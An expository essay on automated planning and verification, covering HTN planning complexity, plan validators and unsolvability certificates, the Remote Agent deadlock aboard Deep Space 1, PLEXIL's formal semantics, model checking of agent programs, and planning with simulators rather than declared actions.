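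*A Structural Complexity Analysis of Hierarchical Task Network Planning* (Brand, Ganian and colleagues, 2024) gives a proof that can be illustrated with a warehouse. Several jobs are under way at once, each with its own order of loads and unloads, and a single log lists these actions without job numbers. An auditor wants to know whether the log is a mixture of these jobs, with each job in its proper order. This problem is NP-complete, even with only two kinds of action and no preconditions or effects. The first load in the log could belong to any job that begins with a load, and a wrong guess may not cause trouble until hundreds of entries later. The problem becomes easy if every log entry carries its job number.

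If the HTN puts all tasks in a fixed order, verification amounts to checking whether a sentence fits a grammar, which compilers do routinely in polynomial time. But Lin and colleagues proved that adding variables makes HTN verification PSPACE-hard, while classical plans can still be verified in polynomial time.

Erol, Hendler and Nau proved in *Complexity Results for HTN Planning* (1994) that no algorithm can decide for every HTN problem whether a plan exists. Their proof uses grammars that rewrite symbols step by step until only letters remain. HTN methods can imitate the rewriting rules, with tasks as symbols and actions as letters. The proof takes two grammars and runs a task for each side by side. Whenever the first task produces a letter, the second has to produce the same letter before the first can continue. A plan therefore exists exactly when the two grammars can generate at least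 one string in common, and no algorithm can decide this for every pair of grammars.

The result holds even though the number of states is finite. A classical planner can cut out any detour that returns to an earlier state, so it has only finitely many plans to consider. An HTN task may require such a detour, as in Erol and colleagues' example of a round trip to New York, which ends in the state where it began. An HTN planner can eventually find a plan if one exists, but it may search forever if none does.

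Authors can avoid this by writing methods in which no task reappears in its own breakdown, or by fixing the order of all tasks. However, the limit is hard to see. Tang and Bercher (2026), in *Symmetries and Other Variations of "End-Recursive" HTN Problems*, start from a known safe class, in which each method, and the initial list of tasks, contains at most one task that needs further breakdown, and that task comes last. They relax this restriction by lifting it from the initial list, and by letting the task come first in some methods and last in others. Either change alone leaves the problem PSPACE-complete, but both together make it undecidable. Tang and Bercher also found that recent papers cite Erol and colleagues' proof but define the safe class more narrowly than Erol and colleagues did, which seems to have gone unnoticed. An author who relies on such a class would be wise to have a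 program check that the methods and initial tasks belong to it.

### Restrictions matter more than the label

A notation can also be easy to read but very hard to check. A knowledge-based program is a plan that branches on what the agent knows, such as "if you know that the door is open, move the cart; otherwise, test the door". Zanuttini, Lang and colleagues describe such programs as more compact, readable and explainable than ordinary branching plans. But verifying one requires following every set of situations that the agent might consider possible. Lang and Zanuttini proved in *Knowledge-Based Programs as Plans* that verification is Π₂ᵖ-complete for programs without loops and EXPSPACE-complete for programs with them. A short program with loops and n true-or-false variables can run for 2^(2ⁿ) steps before it stops, which is over four billion steps for n = 5.

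Most people would call HTN methods declarative, and perhaps knowledge-based programs as well. Even a classical planning language loses its guarantees if it allows function symbols, which let a model build new objects out of old ones without limit. Aiello and Georgievski point out that the number of states can then be infinite, and a planner may search forever for a plan that does not exist. By contrast, a Python function without loops, recursion or outside calls is easy to check.

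Restricting what a language can express makes analysis possible, and the label "declarative" guarantees very little. A classical plan takes little computation to validate because its notation has no loops, hidden inputs or unlimited data. An engineer who wants to know how far a tool can analyse a plan language should check what the language leaves out and whether it lets plans call Lisp or Python code.

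### Other results from declared actions

Validation uses the table of actions in the most basic way. Planning programs can derive a good deal more from it, starting with the reason for each step. A causal link records that one step makes a condition true and that a later step, or the goal, needs it. The cart plan has these links between its steps:

- load → parcel on cart → unload
- open-door → door open → move
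- move → cart at B → unload
- unload → parcel at B → goal

To find a plan's causal links, a program goes through each precondition and looks for the last earlier step that made it true. If the manager asks why the plan opens the door, the program can follow the links to explain that the cart needs an open door to move, that the cart has to be at B before anyone can unload it, and that unloading puts the parcel where the goal requires it. SHRDLU could explain why it had moved the pyramid because it kept a record while it worked. Causal links allow a similar explanation before the plan is carried out.

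A program can also use the links to work out which steps can be done in either order. For example, load and open-door can be done in either order because no link connects them and neither undoes what the other needs.

In another useful calculation, the delete relaxation, a program ignores all negative effects, so a statement stays true once it has become true. Bylander's results imply that deciding whether a plan exists then takes polynomial time, provided the preconditions are positive. Finding the shortest relaxed plan is still hard, so planners find a reasonably short one and use its length to estimate the distance to the goal. From the start of the delivery, the relaxed plan has four actions, which happens to match the actual distance.

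Any solution to the real problem also solves the relaxed one, so if the relaxed problem has no solution, neither does the real one. Suppose the cart has driven to bay B without the parcel. The parcel can be loaded only when the cart is at A, and no action brings the cart back there, so even the relaxed problem has no solution. The program has therefore proved that the parcel can't be delivered.

The relaxation also helps find landmarks, which are conditions that every plan must make true at some point. To test whether "door open" is a landmark, a program removes every action that opens the door and looks for a relaxed plan. It finds none, so every possible delivery in this model opens the door. A firm that stores frozen food in bay B would want to know this before buying a second cart.

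Francès, Ramírez and colleagues state in *Purely Declarative Action Representations are Overrated* that planners derive these estimates and landmarks from the written preconditions and effects, and cannot derive them from the state model alone. Planners can also search by calling a simulator that returns only the next state, but they then need another source of guidance.

### Proving that no plan exists

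Anyone can validate a plan that a planner returns, but users normally have to trust a report that no plan exists, and that report can be wrong. Some planners translate the question of whether there is a plan of a given length into a logical formula and pass it to a general solver. *Formally Verified SAT-Based AI Planning* (2020) presents a translation with a machine-checked proof of correctness. Using this translation showed that a state-of-the-art planner sometimes wrongly reported that no plan of a given length existed.

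A planner can avoid the problem by supplying a certificate. Take the insurer's demand for a delivery that ends with the door closed. The relaxation is no help here, because it treats the door as still closed after someone has opened it, and so it finds a relaxed plan. But no real plan exists, and a set of eight states proves it. The set contains all six states with the door open, and the two states in which the door is closed, the cart is at A and the parcel is at A or on the cart. Checking the certificate takes three tests:

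1. The initial state is in the set.
2. No action leads from a state in the set to a state outside it.
3. No state in the set has both the parcel at B and the door closed.

The cart can therefore never leave the set, so it cannot reach the goal, which lies outside. The firm needs either a fifth action, close-door, or a less strict insurer. An engineer can also start the analysis from an outcome that nobody should be able to bring about. One existing algorithm lists every loop-free plan for that outcome, then computes the smallest set of changes to the actions that blocks them all.

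*Formally Verified Validator for Unsolvability Certificates for Automated Planning*, listed in Reservoir, the package registry for Lean 4, contains a validator for a certificate system that Salomé Eriksson described in a 2019 doctoral thesis. The validator is proved correct in Lean, a programming language that also supports machine-checked proofs. *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems* (2025) extends verified certification to problems whose actions take time. Certificates are not always practical, because unless the complexity classes NP and PSPACE are equal, some unsolvable problems have no short certificate in any system.

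### Tools for analysing ordinary code

Programmers also have tools for analysing procedural code, such as static analysers, which examine a program without running it. Rice's theorem means that no analyser can be exactly right about every program, and designers often let it raise false alarms rather than miss a fault. An analyser that treats the clock as unknown would take seconds to find two possible endings for `deliver`, one of them with the parcel still on the cart. The manager who watched a month of daytime deliveries learned nothing about the evenings. If a scheduler only ever calls the function at nine in the morning, the warning is a false alarm, but somebody still has to check the scheduler. Type checkers similarly reject some harmless programs to guarantee that the ones they accept are free of certain errors.

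Programmers can go further and add contracts, which state what must be true before a call and what the call guarantees afterwards. For `cart.move("B")`, the contract would require the cart to be at A and the door to be open, and would guarantee that the cart ends up at B and is no longer at A. The third row of the table of actions contains the same information. Writing contracts for all four calls would therefore produce the warehouse's domain model in a different file.

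With the contracts in place, the engineer can prove that `deliver` gets the parcel to B if the clock shows an hour before 18 when the function reads it and all four calls keep their contracts. The theorem states the hidden rule as an assumption, so someone who reads only the theorem knows more about evening deliveries than someone who reads only the plan's four action names.

The verified plan validators show that such proofs are possible for real programs. They are ordinary code with loops, and each has a proof that covers every possible input. Abdulaziz and Lammich used Isabelle, which accepts a theorem only if a small kernel has checked every inference. The tools around the kernel help people construct proofs, but a bug in one of them cannot let a false theorem through.

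The same arrangement makes it safe to let AI systems write proofs, because the kernel applies the same rules whoever the author is. AI systems now produce machine-checked proofs of difficult results. Until recently, the main argument against proving ordinary software correct was the expert labour it took. That argument is weakening, and so is the part of the case for declarative plans that relied on it.

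An AI system can still prove the wrong theorem. Suppose it proves that `deliver`, whenever it finishes, never leaves the parcel on the floor of bay A. This is true at every hour, but after six o'clock the parcel is left on the cart. A manager could easily mistake the theorem for a guarantee of delivery. No kernel can detect the mistake, because the proof is correct. Somebody who knows what the warehouse is for has to read the theorem and notice that it leaves out bay B. The validator has the same limitation. It accepted an open door until the auditor thought of adding "door closed" to the goal.

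A proof also cannot establish that the contracts are true of the world. The contract for `door.open()` specifies that the door will be open afterwards, as does the second row of the domain model. Both are wrong if the guard has locked the door. If the door belongs to a service that another company runs, the contract is a promise from that company, which may change its software at any time.

Some practical differences remain. The seven-line validator works for every plan in every classical domain, so checking a new plan only requires running it again. When `deliver` changes, its proof generally has to be checked again and often repaired. A declared model also makes it easier to answer questions that nobody foresaw. An auditor who becomes worried about frozen food can test for a landmark the same afternoon. The owner of `deliver` would have to formulate a new theorem and obtain a proof, though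 an AI system might well supply the proof within hours.

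## What happened when engineers checked the software that runs plans?

A validated plan is of little use if the executor doesn't follow it. Executors are programs, usually written in general-purpose code, and they have faults of their own. NASA encountered such a fault in May 1999, when a system called the Remote Agent took control of the spacecraft Deep Space 1. In *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, Havelund, Lowry and colleagues call the Remote Agent's flight the first operational use of artificial intelligence in space flight.

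### The Remote Agent

Spacecraft operators usually send detailed sequences of timed commands. The Remote Agent's operators instead sent goals, such as thrusting with the ion engine for at most 12 hours, and three onboard programs worked out how to achieve them.

The planner chose and scheduled activities from a declared model of the spacecraft. *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) prints the model's entry for thrusting, which takes about ten lines. The entry requires the engine to be on standby immediately before and after thrusting and the spacecraft to point in one direction throughout, and it lists the power used as 2,416 watts. Bernard, Dorais and colleagues expected this format to make the flight rules substantially easier for mission engineers to understand and verify. The diagnosis program, Livingstone, also relied on declared models. It looked for a combination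 of working and broken parts consistent with the commands sent and the sensor readings received.

The third program, the executive, carried out the plans. It broke each activity into smaller steps, sent the commands and responded to failures. Like the Procedural Reasoning System, it used procedures that people had written in advance, here in a plan language built from Lisp macros. The executive was multithreaded, so it ran several tasks at once, and a scheduler could pause one task between two instructions to let another continue.

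Tasks running at the same time can conflict, such as when one needs the camera on and another needs it off. Each task therefore had to lock any property it was meant to achieve, by entering it in a table. A separate database recorded which properties currently held on the spacecraft. A background task, the daemon, compared the table with the database whenever either changed. If the camera went off while a task had it locked on, the daemon had to start a recovery and interrupt the task.

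### The check in 1997

Two years before the flight, Havelund and colleagues examined this part of the executive with SPIN, a model checker. SPIN explores every reachable state of a model of the system to check whether a stated property can fail. If it finds a failure, it prints the steps that lead to it.

SPIN cannot read Lisp, so the team translated about 3,000 lines of it by hand into 500 lines of PROMELA, SPIN's input language. They left out most details unrelated to the lock table and included only a few tasks and properties so that SPIN could finish its search. The modelling took about 12 person-weeks and the checking about one week. A typical run covered 3,000 to 200,000 states in 20 seconds or less.

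The team checked two properties. One was that every task releases all its locks before it ends. The other was a formula in temporal logic:

□(property broken → ◇ tasks informed)

Here □ means "at every moment" and ◇ means "now or later". The formula requires that whenever a locked property breaks, the system eventually notifies and stops every task that depends on it.

SPIN's output led the team to five errors. One violated the first property, three violated the second, and one made the executive run some code twice, which was wasteful but not serious. The paper's abstract describes all five as concurrency errors, but its main text applies that term only to the first four, which occur only when the scheduler switches tasks at particular moments. The executive's developers acknowledged that testing would probably not have found the errors.

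In one of the errors, the daemon interrupted a task just as the task was about to release a lock. The task ended, and the lock stayed in the table. The programmers had foreseen interruptions and protected the rest of the code against them, but not the few instructions that released the lock.

The team did not prove that their simplifications preserved every error in the Lisp code, so the model may have left some out. But every error they found in the model was also in the Lisp code.

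### An event at the wrong moment

Another of the four errors was in the daemon's main loop, which looks roughly like this in Python.

```python
while True:
    if locks_inconsistent():
        recover()
    if seen == event_count():    # nothing new has happened
        wait_for_event()
    seen = event_count()
```

The event counter goes up by one whenever the table or the database changes, so the daemon can detect changes that happen while it is busy. If the counter has moved, the daemon checks again instead of waiting. Suppose the counter is at 7 and a task is using the camera.

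| Step | Daemon | Rest of the system | Counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | compares table and database, finds no problem | | 7 |
| 2 | compares `seen` with the counter, finds both at 7 | | 7 |
| 3 | paused by the scheduler | the camera goes off, and the database signals an event | 8 |
| 4 | calls `wait_for_event()` and stops | | 8 |
| 5 | still waiting | the task continues without a camera | 8 |

The signal in step 3 has no effect, because it wakes only tasks that are already waiting. The daemon has finished its test by then and doesn't repeat it before it waits. If another event occurs later, the daemon will wake and detect the problem, but otherwise it will wait forever.

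Havelund and colleagues suggested fixing this by putting the test and the wait inside a critical section, a stretch of code during which the scheduler cannot switch to another task. The camera could then go off only before the test, which would detect the change, or after the daemon had begun to wait, when the signal would wake it.

Each line of the loop is reasonable, and an engineer who tests it will almost always see it work, because it goes wrong only if the camera fails in the instant between two instructions. Two tasks of only ten instructions each can also interleave in 184,756 ways, and the tester doesn't control which one the scheduler picks. A model checker covers all of them, and it saves work by checking each state only once, even when different orders lead to it.

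### The deadlock in flight

The Remote Agent took control of Deep Space 1 on the morning of 17 May 1999. By seven the next morning, the team could see that it had not turned off the ion engine as planned. Messages from the spacecraft reported the progress of each activity in the plan, which helped with the diagnosis. Bernard and colleagues knew immediately that the software was still running but had stopped executing the plan, and they could rule out that it had abandoned the plan or merely failed to send one command. The plan showed them which step was missing, but they had to study the executive's code to find out why.

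By late Tuesday afternoon they had found a missing critical section. Two threads in the executive had deadlocked, each waiting for an event that only the other could produce. Like the daemon's loop, the faulty code tested a condition and then waited, with a gap between the two steps. But another event from elsewhere could still wake the daemon, while the other thread here would signal again only after receiving a signal from the first.

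The team had tested the system for months. Nayak, Bernard and colleagues report in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* that the two threads had gone through this code thousands of times on the ground without a deadlock. The project's managers had seen enough of the Remote Agent to let it continue. They rejected the team's proposed patch for the deadlock because it had not been tested enough and they thought the fault was very unlikely to recur within a few hours. But they accepted the team's proposal for a new six-hour set of goals and simulated failures, which the team had designed and tested overnight.

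The managers' choice is some evidence that people trust new goals more easily than new code, at least when the planner and executive have already been tested with similar goals. It doesn't show that people will trust every change to declared data. The same team sometimes left a known fault in the spacecraft model and avoided the situations that would expose it, because even small changes to the model needed laborious retesting.

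During the six-hour run on Friday, some supporting software lost a sensor message, and the Remote Agent's record of the ion engine's state no longer matched the engine. The mismatch was harmless, and the experiment met the rest of its objectives.

### A weekend with the source code

That same Friday, Havelund and colleagues gave themselves until Monday to see whether their methods could have found the deadlock before the flight. They had the executive's source code and knew that the failure involved communication between a planner process and an executive process, but the flight team had not told them where the error was.

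One group read the code and extracted about 700 suspicious lines. On Saturday they gave these to a second group without saying what they suspected. The second group built a small model in Java and checked it with Java PathFinder, a program the team had developed after 1997 to translate Java into PROMELA. On Sunday the second group reported the deadlock that had occurred in flight.

The weekend was only partly a blind test, because members of both groups noticed the resemblance to the daemon's loop, which greatly narrowed the search. They also had to translate the Lisp into Java by hand. Model checking confirmed a suspicion they had formed by reading the code and remembering an earlier error.

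The event counter was also a problem because it can grow without limit, which gives the model infinitely many states. The group made it count 0, 1, 2 and then start again at 0. This simplification was not quite accurate, since three events in quick succession would look like none. The team later built a tool that replaces such a counter with a true-or-false statement, such as "the task's count equals the event's count", and uses an automatic prover to work out how each instruction affects the statement. The simplified program allows everything the original can do, and possibly more, so checking it may produce false alarms but will not miss errors.

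The 1997 check did not prevent the deadlock because the programmers wrote the faulty code after the check ended. The check was also meant to evaluate the method and lacked the resources to cover the whole executive. Its report described the pattern and how to fix it, but nothing stopped a programmer from writing the same pattern in another file.

### PLEXIL's rules for running a plan

A language designer can prevent this kind of error by leaving less to the scheduler, as in PLEXIL, NASA's plan language. A PLEXIL plan is a tree of nodes. The leaves send commands or set variables, and the other nodes group the nodes below them. Start, end, skip and repeat conditions control when each node runs. The executive checks a precondition before the node runs, an invariant while it runs and a postcondition afterwards. Here is most of the warehouse delivery in a simplified notation.

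```
Node Deliver {
  List:
    Node Load     { Command: cart.load(); }
    Node OpenDoor { Skip:    LookupNow(hour) >= 18;
                    Command: door.open();
                    End:     LookupOnChange(door) == "open"; }
    Node Move     { Start:   Load.status == FINISHED AND
                             OpenDoor.status == FINISHED;
                    Pre:     LookupNow(door) == "open";
                    Command: cart.move("B"); }
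}
```

The six o'clock rule now has its own labelled place, but the reader also needs to know what skipping does. *PLEXIL Semantics* (PLEXIL Group, 2021) treats a skipped node as finished. In the evening, `Move` therefore meets its start condition even though nobody has opened the door, and only the precondition keeps the cart from driving into it. The executive then marks `Move` as failed and records the precondition as the reason. Without the `Pre` line, the plan would still read well, but the cart would damage the door.

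In *A Formal Analysis Framework for PLEXIL*, Dowek, Muñoz and Păsăreanu defined exact rules for the effect of every construct in the language. They then used the proof assistant PVS to prove that the language is deterministic, as its designers intended. For any plan written in PLEXIL, the same readings always lead to the same state. Engineers can therefore record a rover's sensor readings, replay them in a simulator on the ground and see the plan take the same path. Replaying the readings would not have been enough to reproduce the Remote Agent's behaviour, which also depended on when the scheduler switched between threads.

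PLEXIL is deterministic because it runs all ready nodes in lockstep. If one node sets x to y while another sets y to x, both use the old values, so the variables swap. If two nodes set the same variable, the one with the higher priority takes precedence. New events wait in a queue until the plan has finished responding to the previous one. As long as the executive implements the queue correctly, no event can be processed between a test and a wait.

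The proofs also exposed limits. A node whose repeat condition is always true can keep the executive busy forever, so it never gets to the next event. Although PLEXIL is small, it can express any computation, so Rice's theorem applies to its plans. Dowek and colleagues showed that two plans behave the same together as they do separately, but only under an assumption that the actual executive did not clearly satisfy. PLEXIL Group warns that when several nodes are ready in the same cycle, their execution order is unspecified, and recommends writing the order into the plan if it matters.

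### Faults in the language itself

Exact rules make it possible to check individual plans without translating each one by hand. In *A Formal Interactive Verification Environment for the Plan Execution Interchange Language*, Rocha, Cadavid and colleagues wrote PLEXIL's rules in Maude, a language with its own model checker. A user can load a plan and press a button to check all its invariants, or type a formula to check, such as "`Move` eventually finishes". If the check fails, the tool shows the steps that led to the failure, in the same tree layout as the plan. The translation works for any plan in the language, whereas Havelund and colleagues had spent 12 person-weeks modeling one part of one program. However, the tool's results are reliable only if the rules describe PLEXIL accurately.

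In *Analysis and testing of PLEXIL plans* (2014), Biatek, Whalen and colleagues report two faults in those rules, which they found while checking plans of interest to NASA. They used symbolic execution, which runs a program with unknowns in place of actual inputs and works out which values lead down each path. For the Python function `deliver`, the unknown would be the hour h. Symbolic execution would find one path for h < 18 and another for h ≥ 18, and could then supply a test case for each, such as h = 9 and h = 19.

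One fault, in the definition of if-then-else, could cause plans to deadlock. If-then-else belongs to an extended version of PLEXIL that a translator turns into the core language. The other fault was in the core language and could make the executive crash. Neither contradicts the proof of determinism, because a plan that deadlocks at the same point every time is still deterministic. Dowek and colleagues had proved the properties they set out to prove, which did not include freedom from deadlock.

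If-then-else is probably the easiest construct to read in any plan language. Someone reviewing a plan to move the cart if the door is open, and otherwise wait, would have no reason to suspect a deadlock, because the fault was in the definition of if-then-else that all such plans shared.

### Checking an agent program together with its interpreter

Model checkers can also run the interpreter itself, so that the check covers both the plan and the code that executes it. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues did this in *Model checking agent programming languages* (2011) for belief-desire-intention languages, which grew out of the Procedural Reasoning System. They built a Java toolkit for writing interpreters for these languages. A later version of Java PathFinder, which runs Java programs directly, then explores every way the interpreter can execute a given agent program.

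The properties can mention an agent's beliefs, goals and intentions as well as its actions. In one example, several agents bid in an auction, and the property is that the highest bidder eventually believes it has won. An engineer can therefore check both an action and the reasons for it, which the interpreter stores as data.

The method was slow. Dennis and colleagues compared three ways of checking the same property of two robots that collect and burn rubbish on a 25-square grid.

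| Method | States | Time |
|---|---|---|
| translation into SPIN's input language | 333,413 | 65 seconds |
| earlier system using Java PathFinder | 236,946 | 18 hours |
| new toolkit with Java PathFinder | 23,655 | 9 hours |

SPIN processed about 5,000 states a second, while the new toolkit needed more than a second for each state because the interpreter runs many instructions for every step an agent takes. The number of states also grew exponentially as the team added agents, and their auctions had at most five. The toolkit's time is from 2011 and the other two figures are several years older, so they are a poor guide to speeds on today's computers. With exponential growth, though, a few more agents would still overwhelm a much faster machine.

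SPIN was fast, but it required an encoding made specifically for one agent language, and an error in that encoding could make the result wrong. The toolkit avoids this problem for agents that run on the interpreter it checked. But the toolkit is optimised for model checking rather than everyday use, so a firm might well run its agents on a different interpreter, which the check would not cover.

### Trust in the executor

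A firm that holds its plans as data has to trust the executor to carry them out. Suppose the warehouse's executor waits for the door with a loop like the daemon's. If the door opens after the loop tests it but before the loop starts waiting, the cart stands in front of an open door until morning. An auditor who read the plan and the domain model would have found nothing wrong, because the plan is valid and the model is accurate.

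This arrangement still has the advantage that engineers can check one executor for all the plans. Bernard and colleagues concluded that their tests had concentrated on the spacecraft models and that they should have examined the programs using those models more thoroughly, with formal methods where appropriate. They thought this was worth the expense because these programs stay the same from one mission to the next. But a fault in a shared executor can stop any plan that runs on it.

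The Remote Agent team found problems in the declared parts of the software as well as in the Lisp code, where the deadlock occurred. Of 580 problem reports between April 1997 and April 1999, 233 concerned the planner, 100 the executive and 85 the diagnosis program. About 45% of the reports on the planner were about its declared model, and fewer than 10% were about its search engine. Late in the project, the most serious problem was that the planner often worked correctly but could not find a plan in the time allowed. One such case depended on a particular combination of three durations, and the automatic test generator had covered only pairs.

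A failure could force the planner to make a new plan at any of 172,800 moments, one for each second of the two-day experiment. The engineers studied the model to identify 25 times at which the structure of the plan would change, then ran 88 tests at, near and between those times. They found two new bugs and learned that the planner would fail at about 0.5% of possible starting times, so they prepared emergency procedures for those cases. They could choose so few tests because the constraints were written down where they could study them.

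The counts can't show which kind of representation is more reliable. Some reports were requests for changes or reminders, the three programs did different jobs, and the team tested them to different degrees. The Remote Agent made one flight, and the SPIN, PLEXIL and agent-language studies each covered a handful of programs that the researchers chose. To compare failure rates, several teams would have to build the same system with each kind of representation and run it under the same conditions, and none of these projects did that.

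## Are declarative plans easier to reuse, and what do they give up?

Advocates of declarative plans often say they are easier to reuse as well as to check. Reuse can mean running one planner on many domains, putting one action into many plans, running one plan on many executors, or adapting an old plan to a new goal. Success at one of these is weak evidence of success at the others.

The form of reuse planning researchers have the most experience with is running one planner on many domains. LAMA, one of the strongest planners of the 2010s, can plan how to mix cocktails, rearrange parked cars or clear a Tetris board, using the same code and a different PDDL model each time. The function `deliver` can only take a parcel from bay A to bay B, so a programmer who wants to rearrange cars has to write another one.

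Declared models also make it easy to use one action in many plans. The open-door row of the warehouse's table serves every plan that involves the door, and a planner can combine the rows in ways nobody anticipated. But an action depends on assumptions about the domain it was written for. Suppose the firm copies the table to a warehouse where the carts run on batteries. An action leaves unchanged whatever its row doesn't list, so a validator will accept a plan that drives a cart all day without recharging it. Somebody has to notice that the move row needs a precondition and an effect for battery charge.

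One plan can run on many executors only if they interpret it the same way, which is partly why PLEXIL's designers proposed a common language. For example, if a door closed halfway through a move, an executor with PRS's passive version of "preserve" would run the same plan differently from one with the active version.

### Adapting an old plan

Adapting an old plan is not always quicker than making a new one, even when little has changed. Suppose a warehouse has a chute from bay A to bay B, and the delivery plan is the single step of sending the parcel down it. If somebody blocks the chute, only one fact has changed, but the old plan is no help, and the planner has to work out the delivery by cart from scratch.

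Any planning problem, however hard, can be turned into a problem of adapting an old plan by adding an action that reaches the goal in one step, supplying the plan that uses it, and then removing the action. A method that could always adapt plans quickly could therefore solve every planning problem quickly. Nebel and Koehler (1995) proved in *Plan Reuse versus Plan Generation* that adapting a plan has no guaranteed advantage over planning from scratch. Adapting can even be strictly harder if the planner must keep as much of the old plan as possible, because it then has to find the closest working plan rather than any working plan.

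These are worst-case results. Adapting a plan may still save time in practice, and sometimes there is little choice but to adapt it. *The actor's view of automated planning and acting* (Ghallab, Nau and Traverso, 2014) describes a traveller going from Trento in Italy to Canberra who books the flights in advance but leaves lunch at Milan airport and the way to the bus in Sydney for later. When a delay in Hong Kong makes the last connection impossible, the traveller has to revise the plan from wherever they are. Ghallab and colleagues argue that an automated agent should likewise continually extend and repair its plans as it acts.

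Adapting an existing plan can also save an auditor's time. An auditor who has approved a plan of forty steps would rather review two changed steps than forty new ones. A program can list the differences between two declarative plans and validate the new one in full, so the auditor can concentrate on the changes. This may well justify adapting a plan even when the search is slower.

### Planning with actions the planner cannot read

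Francès and colleagues asked how much a planner would lose if it could not derive estimates and landmarks from written preconditions and effects. They gave it a simulator, a program that lists the actions available in a state and returns the state each one leads to. The planner could see the facts in each state and the conditions in the goal, but not the preconditions and effects of each action.

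Their method relies on the novelty of each state, which is the size of the smallest set of facts that are true together for the first time in the search. A state has novelty 1 if it contains a fact that no earlier state had. It has novelty 2 if all its facts have appeared before but two of them have never occurred together. A search called IW(1) explores states in order of their distance from the start and discards any with novelty above 1, while IW(2) also keeps those with novelty 2.

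Here is what happens in the warehouse. The start contributes the facts "cart at A", "parcel at A" and "door closed".

| Steps taken | What is new | Novelty | IW(1) | IW(2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| load | parcel on cart | 1 | keeps | keeps |
| open-door | door open | 1 | keeps | keeps |
| load, open-door | parcel on cart with door open | 2 | discards | keeps |
| open-door, move | cart at B | 1 | keeps | keeps |
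| load, open-door, move | parcel on cart with cart at B | 2 | never reaches | keeps |
| load, open-door, move, unload | parcel at B | 1 | never reaches | keeps |

IW(1) fails because it discards the state in which the loaded cart is in front of the open door. IW(2) finds the plan but saves no work here, because it visits all seven states that the cart can reach. It saves work on larger problems. If 100 facts can be true, there are 100 single facts and 4,950 pairs, so IW(2) keeps at most 5,050 states, while the full problem could have more than 10³⁰ states.

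Many standard problems are easy for IW(1) or IW(2) when the goal is a single fact, but real goals usually combine several, so Francès and colleagues built a two-stage planner.

1. It runs IW(1) from the start and looks for a separate plan for each part of the goal. If that fails for any part, it tries IW(2), unless the problem has more than 40,000 possible actions. The facts that these small plans make true become likely subgoals. If the small plans don't cover the whole goal, every fact counts as a subgoal.
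2. It then searches for a plan for the whole goal, exploring the states with the lowest novelty first. It compares a state only with earlier ones that had the same number of goals unmet and had reached the same number of subgoals on the way. An old fact can therefore count as new again after the planner has made progress.

In the cart example, the likely subgoals are "parcel on cart", "door open", "cart at B" and "parcel at B". These are the same four conditions that the causal links contained, but here the planner finds them by trial, without reading any preconditions.

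Francès and colleagues tested the simulation planner on 380 competition problems from 19 domains, with an hour and 16 gigabytes of memory for each. It solved 282. LAMA, which reads the actions, solved 264, and the best planner that could read them solved 283. Results varied widely by domain. The simulation planner solved 19 city traffic problems to LAMA's 5, but only 9 cocktail-mixing problems to LAMA's 19. It did badly where even a single goal depends on many facts at once, and where achieving one goal tends to interfere with another.

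So on these problems, declared actions gave the best planners almost no advantage overall. But the planner still received every state as a list of facts, in terms chosen by the people who wrote the PDDL models. A simulator written for another purpose might provide less helpful state descriptions, which would give the planner less information to use.

Giving up declared actions also made some problems much easier to write down. In Pacman, each ghost moves to the neighbouring square closest to the player. This rule takes a few lines of code but is awkward to express in PDDL. Francès and colleagues used a mixed language, in which a declared action can call a procedure that works out where the ghosts go.

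### What an auditor loses with a simulator

A competition measures whether a planner finds a plan. Auditors also need to know what will be true of plans that haven't been made yet, and a simulator is much less useful for this than the table of actions.

| Question | With declared actions | With a simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Does this plan reach the goal? | run the validator | run the plan |
| Why can't the cart move? | "missing: door open" | the action is unavailable |
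| Does every delivery open the door? | test for a landmark | try everything that is possible with the door closed |
| Can a delivery end with the door closed? | check a certificate | search every reachable state |

Validating a single plan is as easy as before. An auditor can answer the other questions by trial and error when the problem is small. The certificate for the closed door had eight states, so an auditor could check it with 32 simulator calls, one for each of the four actions in each state. But a useful certificate for a large problem may describe millions of states with a short formula, and a program can reason about all of them at once only if the actions' effects are written down.

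Trial and error also works only if the simulator's results depend on the state alone. If its code reads the computer's clock, as `deliver` does, an auditor who runs all 32 tests in the morning won't learn how it behaves in the evening. Francès and colleagues tested whether planners need declared actions to search, and concluded that declarative languages remain important for modelling. A firm should reconsider PDDL if it adopted the language purely for speed, but not if it adopted it for auditing.

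### Two models of one action

The firm could let its planner use a simulator and keep the table of actions for its auditors, but it would then have two models of every action, and they might not match. Many firms already have this problem, because the planner uses a descriptive model of what an action achieves and the executor uses an operational model of how to perform it.

Ghallab and colleagues give the example of a system for the port of Bremen, which handles new cars of 18 brands and has over 120,000 storage places. The plan for a car is always the same and is easy to write by hand: unload, unpack, store, wait for an order, treat and deliver. Carrying out a step such as "store" is harder, because the system has to coordinate the procedures of the gate, the truck and the storage area, and cope with a damaged car or an unavailable area. Ghallab and colleagues call a prepared procedure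 of this kind a skill. A skill can include sensing, loops and processes that run side by side, and a plan is a skill with an especially simple structure. An auditor can read the six steps quickly but will learn very little from them about where a particular car will go.

The more serious danger is that the two models stop matching. Suppose the cart's maker updates `cart.move` so that the cart will not carry more than 200 kilograms. The move row in the table still lists only its two old preconditions. The planner still produces plans for heavier parcels, the validator accepts them, and an auditor approves them, but the cart does not move.

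In *Deliberative Acting, Planning and Learning with Hierarchical Operational Models*, Patra, Mason and colleagues (2021) proposed planning with the operational model itself as a remedy. Their system acts much as PRS does, by choosing among prepared procedures. Before it chooses, a planner simulates the candidates many times, sampling outcomes instead of executing real commands, and recommends the one that does best.

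If `deliver` were one of the candidates and the simulation included a clock, the planner would find that evening runs leave the parcel on the cart. The planner's model couldn't omit the six o'clock rule, because the planner uses the function itself as the model. Its predictions therefore match the code more closely, but a person who wants to know the rule still has to read the function or run it. The planner also needs a stand-in for each basic command, such as opening the door, and each stand-in is another model that somebody has to keep consistent with the real command.

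### NASA's move from declared goals to procedures

The same trade-off has shaped PlanDev (formerly Aerie), a NASA planning system. According to NASA's *Concept of Operations*, many missions copy their planning software from an earlier mission and maintain the copy themselves. PlanDev is meant to replace these copies with one shared system.

Mission engineers describe each type of activity in Java. *Aerie* (Dailis, Ferguson and colleagues, 2023) explains that Java spares them from learning a special language and lets them use existing libraries. One example, an imaging activity, warms up the camera, waits until it is ready, takes the requested number of images and switches the camera off. Planners can add this activity to any number of plans by giving its name, parameters and start time. An action evidently needs a stable name and a clear list of inputs for people to reuse it, but not a declarative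 description.

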